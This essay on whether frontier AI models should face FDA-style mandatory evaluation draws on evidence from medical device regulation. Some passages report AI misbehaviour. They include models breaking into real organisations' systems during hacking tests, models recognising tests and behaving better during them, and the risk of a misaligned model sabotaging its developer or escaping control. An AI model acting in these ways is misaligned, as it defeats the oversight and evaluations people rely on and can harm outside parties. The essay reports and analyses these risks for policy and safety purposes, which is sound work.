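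The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group published on 4 December, is closer to PMA. It would require independent safety testing before anyone deployed or used the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because testing would be required before any use, a developer could not avoid it by keeping a powerful model for its own staff.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also suggests a wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. The wait would not necessarily delay customers' access, since a company could sell a model while waiting to use it for its own research.

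Others have proposed requiring three to nine months of public use before a company may use a model to help with internal research. Lorica doubts that this would work, because ordinary customers might use a model for months without revealing what it would do with access to the company's research tools and training systems.

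## Which differences between devices and AI models matter most?

An AI model can harm people who never chose to use it, and once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it. So review before release could do more good for some AI models than for most medical devices. But a clinical trial can measure how often a heart valve fails within a year, while nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

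### Where FDA-style approval fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's approach would suit frontier models. The paper calls this approach approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator can refuse them. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. The same should be true of AI developers, since they release new models often.

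Carpenter and Ezell then describe conditions that the FDA's approach depends on and that AI may not meet. One is a clearly defined product. Hip implants of a given design are much the same, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients. But a model's behaviour can change when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on a small set of examples) or connects it to new tools. It is then unclear whether it is still the same product, and whether a fault in one version is evidence of a fault in another.

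Regulators may also find it harder to decide whom to regulate. A few well-known companies develop frontier models today, but cheaper training could bring in many smaller ones. Businesses that build products on a model also affect its safety, and they often know too little about the model to test it properly.

The risks of AI models are less familiar. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have decades of data on how often it occurs. People can list some of the ways AI might go wrong but can't put probabilities on them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be dangers that no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the financial stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

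A regulator would also struggle to see what developers were doing. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and public registers, while an AI company can test a model privately and write down little. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish their studies. Five years after it approved the new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further. Banks get much closer attention. The United States had more than 60,000 government bank examiners in 2022, while the AI evaluation group METR has six people inside Anthropic.

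The last difficulty is enforcing an approval requirement. Much of the FDA's enforcement power comes from health insurers, which rarely pay for unapproved treatments, but nothing similar stops a business from using an unapproved AI model. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners might notice, but a developer could move to a country with looser rules, and its model could still cause harm in the country it left. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs.

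These differences don't rule out approval, because the conditions the FDA now works under developed over decades. A 1906 law let the US government take drugs off the market but not block them beforehand. The government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after several crises and after advances in pharmacology and statistics had made better tests possible. Lighter AI rules, such as incident reporting requirements, could likewise help regulators learn what to measure. Looser rules abroad also don't always lower standards. Europe long had weaker drug rules than the United States and moved towards the American ones.

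Carpenter and Ezell also see the weakness in this gradual approach. Regulators learned from early drug disasters because there was time to change the law before the next one. If the first AI disaster were bad enough, changing the law afterward would be too late.

### Harm to people who never chose the product

A faulty heart valve mainly endangers the patient, who stood to benefit from the valve and could have refused it. An AI model can harm people who had no choice about its use, such as patients whose operations are cancelled after someone uses the model to break into their hospital's computers.

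Suppose each unit of a product is worth $100 to its buyer and causes $150 of expected harm. A buyer who knows about the harm and would suffer it will turn the product down. If the harm falls on strangers, the buyer will still want the product, and the company can make money selling it. Peltzman's argument that buyers of bad drugs would learn from experience and stop buying them doesn't apply when other people suffer the harm.

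Frontier AI models can harm people other than the buyer and the seller, which considerably strengthens the case for review. A regulator only has to account for harm that the buyer and seller ignore, whereas with devices it may have to know better than patients and doctors what is good for them. Lawsuits could make a company account for some of the harm to others, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

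The argument applies only to some uses of AI models. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice mainly harms the person who asked, so in that respect it resembles a device. Strangers can also lose from delay, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software can protect people who have never heard of the model. This was part of OpenAI's objection to the limits on GPT-5.6.

### Harm that a recall cannot stop

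Faulty devices usually hurt patients one at a time, so a recall can prevent some of the harm. Sprint Fidelis, a defibrillator wire prone to fracturing, was on sale for three years before its recall. That was far too long, but the recall still spared everyone who would have received the wire afterwards. When regulators can stop harm partway through, they can reasonably approve a product sooner.

Some AI harms also build up gradually, and a developer can often respond to these faster than a device maker could. When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can change it or switch it off for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable. A device maker can't do this with wires already implanted in patients' chests. If the worst a model could do was help with a growing number of frauds, there would be less reason to review it before release than to review an implant.

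An engineered disease would be different, because withdrawing the model after the first infections would not end the outbreak. Under the earlier formula for test length, catching defects soon after sale can replace some of the testing before sale. But if all the harm follows from a single event, catching the defect afterwards prevents none of it, so the test before sale can't be shortened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

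However, a severe imagined harm is not enough to justify a long wait. The formula multiplies the harm by its probability and by the speed at which tests find the defect, and for catastrophic AI risks, the probability and the speed are largely guesses. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest possible rule only because someone can describe a world-ending disaster.

Downloadable models make even gradual harm hard to stop. After a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and train the safeguards out of it. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable before bringing it back, but could not have added one to millions of private copies. A regulator can still allow a model after holding it back for a month, but nobody can take back published weights. It therefore seems odd that the US government's framework leaves out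 open-weight models, since later fixes are least able to replace a pre-release check for them.

A national review would do less good if people could already download an equally capable model from another country. A reviewer should therefore ask how much danger the new model would add. If it would add very little, blocking it would mostly hurt its developer and users.

A medical device that fails review can sit in a warehouse without hurting anyone, but an AI model can still be a risk if it is never released because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, somebody could steal it. A regulator that refused to approve a model would therefore also have to consider the developer's computer security.

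### Use before release

An AI company can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training it, whereas a device company has little use for a pacemaker it can't sell. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* reported that Anthropic's staff "heavily used" an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 to write software and produce training data for other models.

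Developers and evaluators take the dangers of internal use seriously. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic thinks a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. That makes sense because a model working inside the company may have access to the research systems that produce the next model.

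Testing an AI model can also harm outsiders who, unlike participants in a drug or device trial, have not agreed to take part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that customers get. One break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

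A check just before release comes too late for all of this. Device law already requires a company to get FDA's permission earlier, before it tries a risky device on American patients. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that only the largest AI projects need approval, both before large-scale training and before deployment. It lists five obstacles, including developers who deploy without permission and the lack of reliable experiments on models.

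Anthropic reviews models before its own staff use them, but a company can change or drop a rule it sets for itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that one of its safety frameworks has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei answered that the company needed the flexibility.

A longer wait before release does not reduce the risk inside a company if its staff keep using a dangerous model in the meantime. Internal use is therefore a good reason to review models earlier, but not to delay their release longer.

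### Specialists and ordinary users

American stent trials were worthwhile because cardiologists waited for the results before using a new stent widely. A bad stent therefore reached fewer patients in its first months than if every doctor had switched at once.

Roughly a billion people use AI, and most don't wait for evidence. Many get a new model automatically, in an app they already have, on the day it comes out. Few will read a safety report. Publishing test results would therefore change users' choices much less than trial results changed doctors' choices, although businesses and journalists might pass on the main findings. A power to keep dangerous models off the market would protect these users better than a report.

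Users can judge many things about an AI model for themselves. A programmer can see within minutes whether a model's code runs, but a patient can't tell whether another stent would have worked better. So there is little reason to copy the part of premarket approval that makes a company prove its product is effective. Reviewers would do more good by looking for dangers that users can't see or that fall on other people.

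Developers can also recreate some of the doctors' caution by releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI planned to do by starting GPT-5.6 with 20 partners. A small first group limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. It helps less with rare faults, or with misuse by people a developer wouldn't choose as partners.

### When does an update become a new product?

Most devices change in small steps. The 510(k) route suits this because a company can get a new version cleared by showing that it is similar to an older one, in a chain of comparisons that may go back to a device from before 1976. Small changes to a cleared device don't need a new clearance. A change does need one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the device's purpose in a major way, and the company itself first decides whether that is the case.

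The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, whether the 510(k) route protected patients. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that 510(k) shows that a device is about as safe as its predecessor, and was never designed to show that the device is safe. Nobody had systematically assessed the individual pre-1976 devices at the start of these chains of predecessors. Since 1990, the FDA has been able to ask for clinical evidence when a new device's technology differs from its predecessor's. Yet the FDA found substantial equivalence for 99.5% of the devices with new technology that it ruled on in 2005–2007.

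The committee concluded that adjusting 510(k) could not make it a real test of safety as long as equivalence remained the standard. It recommended replacing the route once FDA had gathered enough information to design a better one, but FDA still uses 510(k).

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* disagreed, arguing that there was no evidence that 510(k) systematically let unsafe devices through. The institute generally favours lighter regulation, but the Institute of Medicine had said something quite similar on this point. Its committee saw no public health crisis and did not claim that any particular device was unsafe, but it complained that the data collected after sale were too poor to tell whether devices were safe. Because so little evidence had been collected, the lack of evidence of harm is not very reassuring.

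*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 510(k) devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had relied for clearance on an older device that had also had a Class I recall. Devices with such a predecessor were about six times as likely as others to have a Class I recall themselves. Some may have inherited a bad design, but risky types of device also tend to be recalled more often, so a device and its predecessor may both be recalled even if their designs differ.

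Most recalled devices can still be used as a basis for comparison when FDA reviews a new device. The law rules out a device only if FDA orders it off the market or a court finds that it breaks the rules, and companies nearly always recall devices voluntarily.

AI software in medical devices created a further problem because its makers may want to retrain it often. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that the FDA had authorised more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024. In December 2022, Congress let the agency approve planned changes in advance. The company describes the changes it plans, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

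For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The maker could promise in its plan to release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the original on a fixed set of scans. If the plan did not mention children, using the software on them would need a new application.

Congress also addressed the problem of small changes adding up over a long chain of comparisons. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one must use the version that FDA reviewed, not one that the existing device's maker later changed under its plan. The same problem could arise with AI models. If a rule allowed any update that scored no more than 5% higher than the previous version on a test of hacking ability, ten updates could each pass and together raise the score by 63%. Comparing each update with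 the last fully reviewed version would prevent this.

AI regulators would also need to decide what counts as a new model. The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure but can be a misleading guide to how much the model has changed. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model takes a tiny fraction of that. Names are just as unreliable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model but different safeguards, and Anthropic thought only one of them was fit for public release.

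A better definition would consider what a model can do, what protects it and who can use it. A rule based on this definition might treat common changes as follows.

| Change | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors or adjusting tone | Allow under an approved plan, after rerunning fixed tests |
| Further training to improve coding | Rerun the hacking tests, with a full review if the score passes a set limit |
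| Adding a safeguard | Allow at once and report it |
| Removing a safeguard or publishing the weights | Full review, even if the model itself is unchanged |
| Connecting the model to new tools or letting it work unsupervised for longer | Test the model together with the tools |
| Training a new model from scratch | Full review |

Developers need to be able to add safeguards quickly, because a rule that made them wait for permission would leave a known weakness open. Coding improvements are harder to approve in advance. Training a general-purpose model to write better code may also make it better at hacking, and training it for one task can change how it behaves in others. By contrast, the maker of stroke software can predict what retraining might break, because the software has one job and experts can usually agree on the right answer. Advance approval would therefore work best for narrow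 changes, and a regulator would have to keep checking abilities the developer had not meant to change.

### What an AI evaluation can reveal

A clinical trial records what happens to people from the group that will use the device, ideally with a comparison group. Many American device trials fall well short of this, and often measure a stand-in for the outcome patients care about. Testers of catastrophic AI risks always have to use a stand-in, because they can't risk a real disaster to find out whether a model would cause one. For example, they test whether the model can answer questions about dangerous viruses or break into a practice network.

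The closest thing to a clinical trial for an AI model is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Amodei, in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic has seen worrying results in such trials of biological tasks. These trials can show whether a model helps, but not how many people would want to misuse it or whether they would manage the steps the trial left out.

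AI testers also have advantages over doctors who test devices. They can run the same model thousands of times in a day, try to provoke its worst behaviour and give an older model the same task for comparison. If a model breaks into the practice network, the testers know it has that ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because someone else might succeed with better instructions or tools.

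Even a very large number of tests can leave a lot of doubt about rare events. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate p could still be as high as the value that makes such luck a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 1,313 patients in the trials of a typical American stent had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 440. A million tests of an AI model with no failures would lower that limit to 3 in a million, but if people used the model a billion times a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and users keep doing things that no tester thought of.

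Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it than they otherwise would. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the usual safety tests. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no clear claims to check.

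Testers have trouble measuring even a model's abilities, which should be easier to measure than its intentions. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The available tasks were probably too short to test the model's limits, and running more short ones would not have made the estimate more precise.

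METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much judgement is still needed after testing. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion.

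In October, METR concluded of a later report that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk from misaligned models low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain this verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

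A verdict like that won't last, because a model's lack of ability is little evidence that its more capable successor is safe. A good trial of a heart valve, by contrast, remains useful for as long as doctors implant that valve. The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

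METR had much more access for its next review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that the company had set as an early warning. In a similar disagreement over a heart valve, the FDA and the manufacturer would at least have the same count of deaths to work from.

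Readers can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors, which is a reasonable concern. But much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so outside experts might well have read it differently. For PMA devices, by contrast, the FDA publishes summaries of the evidence, and researchers have used them to criticise its decisions.

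Evaluators also rely on evidence from after release. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

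## Would mandatory evaluation make AI slower, safer or both?

Mandatory evaluation would almost certainly delay some frontier models. Whether it made them safer would depend mostly on how quickly the tests could find a dangerous fault. The evidence from medical devices supports the claim that companies produce more evidence when they can't sell without it. It also supports the critics' claim that strict review keeps small firms out. It offers little help in judging the critics' other fear, that politicians would use mandatory evaluation against companies they dislike.

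The dispute intensified in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying whether to require developers to prove that advanced models were safe before release, as drug companies must for new drugs. The White House soon appeared to soften this position, according to *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026). The order Trump signed in June made testing voluntary.

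### Why supporters want review before release

A company that needs permission to sell a product has a strong reason to find out whether it works. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to investigate. AI developers face less pressure because the richest can treat fines as a routine cost. The institute also argues that the FDA has the most power over a company just before a drug goes on sale and much less afterwards.

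Coronary stents support the first point, since FDA-approved stents came with far more published trials than those sold only in Europe. The record on drugs fits the second, since companies had still not finished most of the further studies they had promised years after approval. But companies produce the evidence a regulator asks for, which may not be the evidence people need. Under Europe's MDR, many companies seem to have assembled documents without running new trials. An AI law that demanded a long safety file could have the same result.

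Large AI developers already test their models before launch, so compulsory review would probably add less testing than PMA did for stents. It could still set a common standard for the tests and take the decision about what to publish away from developers.

AI Now does not say whether the United States needs a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so nobody can test it for every use. For these models, the institute suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system, and at least requiring developers to document how they built the model. It would also require developers to show that their products work. This requirement makes most sense when the buyer is not the person affected. For example, an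 employer may be happy with software that ranks job applicants, while the applicants have no way to check whether it ranks them sensibly.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that before the modern FDA existed, a drug company that paid for careful trials put itself at a disadvantage. Once every company had to run them, a company could be careful without losing its place in the market. She would put the burden of proof on AI developers in the same way.

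Anthropic's recent conduct fits this argument. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build later ones, but the company has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory technical testing of frontier models, like that for airplanes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

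Javorsky's best-known example is thalidomide. In 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug because the company had not shown it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. Kelsey could refuse only because the law required companies to get permission before selling a drug. But she also knew of reports of nerve damage from countries where people were already taking thalidomide, and the birth defects were discovered there too. The American review worked partly because people in other countries had used the drug first, and the same may have happened with medical devices.

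Javorsky also credits the FDA with America's lead in biotechnology, which is much harder to establish. She concedes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Neither fact isolates the effect of regulation. Rogers's device study came closer, and found more patents after the FDA relaxed its rules for familiar devices.

### Why critics expect delay and capture

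Critics stress that delay harms people who go uncounted. In 1968, the FDA approved propranolol, the first beta blocker (a type of heart drug) available to Americans, three years after Europeans could get it. It did not approve the drug for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) cites estimates that delays to beta blockers cost thousands of lives a year. Officials have a reason to be too cautious because they take the blame when an approved drug kills someone, but rarely when people die waiting for approval.

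The SAPIEN heart valve shows that delaying approval can cause real harm. But counting only the lives lost while waiting for treatments that turned out well overstates that harm. A fair count would also include devices like CoStar, a stent that looked promising until it did worse than its competitors in a large trial. Grennan and Town weighed the gains and losses from delay for stents in general and found that American delays were close to the best length.

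The same essay compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically lasts. This exaggerates how long review takes, because the 10 to 15 years include laboratory work done before any application. Castro similarly points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. For high-risk devices, most of the delay seems to have come from trials on patients, which take far longer than most tests of an AI model. Reviews of AI models could still be slow if there were too few reviewers, as happened with devices in Europe after 2021.

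Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made the wider case against an AI regulator in 2023, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They argued that a new agency makes sense only if it brings together expertise that government lacks. Different agencies already have the knowledge needed to regulate AI in cars, policing or music, they wrote, so a regulator of all AI would become a miniature version of the whole government. This is a good objection to one agency for every use of AI, but a weaker one to a small body that tests a few models for their ability to help with hacking or biological weapons, because that danger is much the same whatever product contains the model.

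Thierer and Chilson also feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Leading companies could help write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The two were struck by how warmly senators received OpenAI's Sam Altman when he asked for a licensing agency at a 2023 hearing. The American Enterprise Institute likewise argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the costs of approval far more easily than a startup.

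Evidence from medical devices supports the concern that mandatory evaluation would deter new firms. Rogers found that many more entered once the FDA stopped requiring premarket approval (PMA). The effect would be smaller among frontier AI developers, since the cost of training already excludes nearly everyone. It could be much larger among firms that adapt other companies' models, if the law covered them too.

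Supporters of review can also point to examples of regulatory capture. In 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether a study supported the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. According to Javorsky, none said it did, but the FDA approved the drug the next year, and a congressional investigation found that the agency had worked too closely with the manufacturer. Company fees make up an estimated 47% of the FDA's budget. Europe's notified bodies depended on fees from manufacturers who could take their business elsewhere, which was probably worse.

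### Could a government misuse the power?

A government that can delay a company's product can use that power to punish the company. Cato expects an AI version of the FDA to treat politically disfavoured companies harshly, and thinks it especially dangerous to give officials power over a product that people use to express themselves. Castro points to the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which might have gone very differently if the government could easily have blocked all of Anthropic's commercial releases.

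The device studies did not look for political interference, so they can't show how likely it is. Europe's system has some protection against it, because a company can choose among dozens of notified bodies and no single official decides. But the same choice allowed companies to seek out lenient reviewers. Several critics suggest that compulsory review of AI models would violate the constitutional right to free speech. Device law doesn't help answer that question, because medical devices aren't speech.

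The danger remains even without a formal law. Cato considers the informal vetting of 2026 worse than a formal process. It wants Congress to pass a law that limits officials to significant, specific risks and subjects their decisions to oversight. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) similarly complained that there was no neutral way to decide whether Fable was too dangerous to sell.

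Others want testing to stay voluntary. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and a colleague have proposed that developers let CAISI "kick the tires" of new models, according to Lawfare. Developers would not need a licence, but after Fable a company might doubt that it was free to refuse testing. A law that required published reasons and allowed a quick appeal to a court would protect developers better than a voluntary scheme backed by undefined powers.

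### When is waiting worth it?

The earlier formula for the best length of a test shows what the two sides need to settle. As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 1% chance (p0) of a fault that would do $50 billion of harm (H), and each month of waiting and testing costs $100 million (b + c). Without testing, the expected harm is $500 million.

If the tests learn fast, with k = 2, the first month finds about 86% of such faults. The best length is:

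T* = (1/2)·ln(2 × 0.01 × 50,000 / 100) = (1/2)·ln(10) ≈ 1.15 months

This cuts the total cost from $500 million to about $165 million, including $115 million for the wait and the tests. If testing finds faults more slowly, with k = 0.1, the first month finds only about 10% of them. That month prevents about $48 million of expected harm but costs $100 million, so the best length is zero.

The table shows how the best review length, in months, changes with the size of a hypothetical harm when the other numbers stay the same.

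| Speed of the tests | Harm of $50 billion | $500 billion | $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (k = 2) | 1.15 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Medium (k = 0.5) | 1.8 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| Slow (k = 0.1) | 0 | 16.1 | 39.1 |

People whose estimates of the harm differ tenfold disagree by little more than a month about how long to wait before release if tests are fast, but can disagree by 16 months or more if tests are slow. Better tests would therefore shorten the wait when the possible dangers are worst, and make it less important to agree on how bad those dangers are. Carpenter and Ezell also expect better testing methods to ease some of the problems with approving AI models.

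How long an evaluation takes depends on the danger it tests for. Testers can probably find out quickly whether a model can break into a practice network. Finding out whether it would sabotage its developer may take a very long time, especially if the model can detect tests. A single waiting period for every danger would therefore be longer than some tests need and useless for others.

AEI doubts that any test could certify a model as safe. It argues that developers can't predict or eliminate their models' false statements, so a government certificate would give at most a false sense of security. PMA doesn't guarantee safety either, since about a third of the high-risk devices in Mooghali and colleagues' study later had a serious recall. A test that misses half the dangerous faults can still be worth requiring. But if approval made users careless, the missed faults could do more harm, and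 the formula doesn't account for this.

The best length of testing also depends on the cost of delay. If delay costs $1 billion a month and the harm is $50 billion, even the fast tests would only just break even on the first day, so the best length would be zero. Delaying a model used by hundreds of millions of people could well cost $1 billion a month. But people can usually keep using the previous model while they wait, as stent patients could use older stents, so they lose only the improvement.

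If the harm has no upper limit, the formula fails because it calls for endless testing, however small the chance of a disaster, as long as the tests reveal anything at all. The same argument applies against waiting if delay might also lead to a disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the risk of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as one reason not to pause. With unlimited harm on both sides, the formula can't determine how long to test. A regulator would do better to require the model to achieve a set result, such as safeguards that withstand a fixed amount of expert attack. PMA works more like this, since FDA looks for reasonable assurance instead of a set number of months.

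Even if nobody can estimate the harm, we can calculate how large it would have to be to justify a given wait. With the same costs, a two-month test is better than none if the expected harm exceeds about $200 million with fast tests, or $1.1 billion with slow ones. If the chance of a disaster is 1%, the disaster would have to cost more than about $20 billion or $110 billion, respectively. People who can't put a number on a catastrophe might still agree that it would cost more than that, but agreeing that the chance is near 1% is probably harder. If the tests can't detect the danger, waiting longer won't help, however large the harm, and the money should go into inventing better tests.

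### Two or three months in a fast market

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be short for a device but long for an AI model. By the critics' figure, a model lasts 10 to 15 months, so the wait would take up 13% to 30% of that time. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists three recent versions of GLM, a Chinese model, from February, June and August. With releases that close together, the wait could take up most or all of the time before the next version.

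If the wait applied only to public release, customers would get each model later, but the developer could keep working on the next one, and new models could arrive just as often. A wait before internal use, which Amodei proposes, would slow development because developers use each model to help build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on a forecast of technology that doesn't exist yet, but they suggest that a short wait would not halt progress.

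A company could lose its lead by waiting even a short time. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that applied to all of them would put each at much less of a disadvantage, although they would still have rivals abroad.

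On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). These figures measure how long open models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

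The lead limits what one country can gain by waiting. If an equally capable foreign model will be free to download after 93 days, a 90-day American wait can keep that ability from the public for nearly all of those 93 days. A six-month wait would protect people for the first three months and then mainly hurt American companies and their customers. For hacking, where the lead is longer, a longer wait could still do some good. The limit may also shift, because foreign developers that train their models on American models' answers would have to wait for the release too.

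Castro argues that national review would weaken American AI without much reducing access to dangerous abilities. The argument is most convincing when rivals already offer the dangerous ability, or soon will, and the harm can cross borders. A stent sold early in Europe put European patients at risk, but a hacker can use a foreign model to attack an American hospital. A review may increase the risk if it drives users from a model with safeguards to a downloaded one without them.

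Delaying a release reduces risk, rather than just postponing it, if people use the time well. Companies that get early access can fix their software before attackers have the model. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during its recent delay, according to The Straits Times. Delay also helps when a danger is specific to one model. If a model has learned to deceive its developer, holding it back prevents harm that a rival's model with similar abilities might never cause.

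### Design choices that device history supports

Strict review should probably apply only to the riskiest models. Devices that took the US 510(k) route reached Americans almost as early as they reached Europeans, so it is possible to check many products without long delays. Europe overloaded its reviewers by making them re-examine thousands of familiar devices. The evidence on delays is good, but the evidence on safety is weaker, because we can't tell from recall records how many harmful products a stricter 510(k) would have caught. Limiting strict review to the riskiest models also requires AI developers and regulators to identify those models in advance. AI Now pointed out in 2024 that the computing threshold in an earlier federal order was so high that it excluded every model then in use.

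The clearest lesson from medical devices is the danger of starting before there are enough reviewers. Europe had years to prepare for the MDR and still began with too few notified bodies. This is a single case, and an AI reviewer would face a handful of developers instead of thousands of old certificates. But AI evaluators are scarce, and Lorica, who is sceptical of regulation but finds short delays for safety tests reasonable, expects governments to struggle to hire them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's plan would give developers six months after the rules take effect to hire an independent evaluator. Developers could end up competing for the same few experts.

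The plan does address another weakness of the notified bodies, which is that companies can pick the most lenient one. It would rate evaluators and assign them to developers. The European Commission found differences between notified bodies that make this a sensible precaution, although nobody has measured how much harm came from letting companies choose.

Developers also need to know what they must prove. Stern's work suggests that clear guidance speeds up reviews, but the evidence is limited, and guidance is hardest to write for a new danger. For drugs, FDA partly addresses this problem by agreeing with each company on what a trial will measure, and an AI regulator could do the same before a developer's final tests. Much of what this would require has yet to be worked out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a framework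 proposed by OpenAI gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the tests, the thresholds or the evaluators.

The stent trials offer good support for publishing results, even if few users of AI would read a safety report. Publication would also let outside researchers check the regulator's work, as Dhruva and colleagues did with FDA's published summaries. Some findings would have to stay secret, such as instructions for getting round a safeguard. A regulator could publish the method and the overall result and show the rest to a second group of experts.

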